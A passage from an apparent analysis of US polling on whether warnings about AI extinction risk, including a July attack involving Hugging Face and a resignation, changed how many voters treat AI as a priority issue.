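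The comparison is imperfect because the court took away a right that people could already use, whereas a warning takes nothing away. The Hugging Face attack in July was a real event, and AI still ranked far below health care and Iran in October. But in August most of Engagious's participants hadn't heard of the attack, so it may have been too obscure to test the idea.

For now the evidence slightly favours the first reading. By early summer, more than a quarter of voters already called extinction likely, but they gave AI hardly more priority than other voters did. Answers to the one question Quinnipiac asked both before and after the warnings barely changed. But the October polls came only a few weeks after Coxon resigned, which gave people very little time to join a campaign or change how they vote.

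The Argument could learn a lot by asking voters its two questions again in the same words. If the share who think extinction likely grew from 27%, but the share who put AI among their top two issues did not rise above 6%, more Americans would be agreeing with the warnings without more of them making AI a priority. If AI rose into the top two mainly among voters who think extinction likely, that would suggest their belief had begun to affect their priorities.
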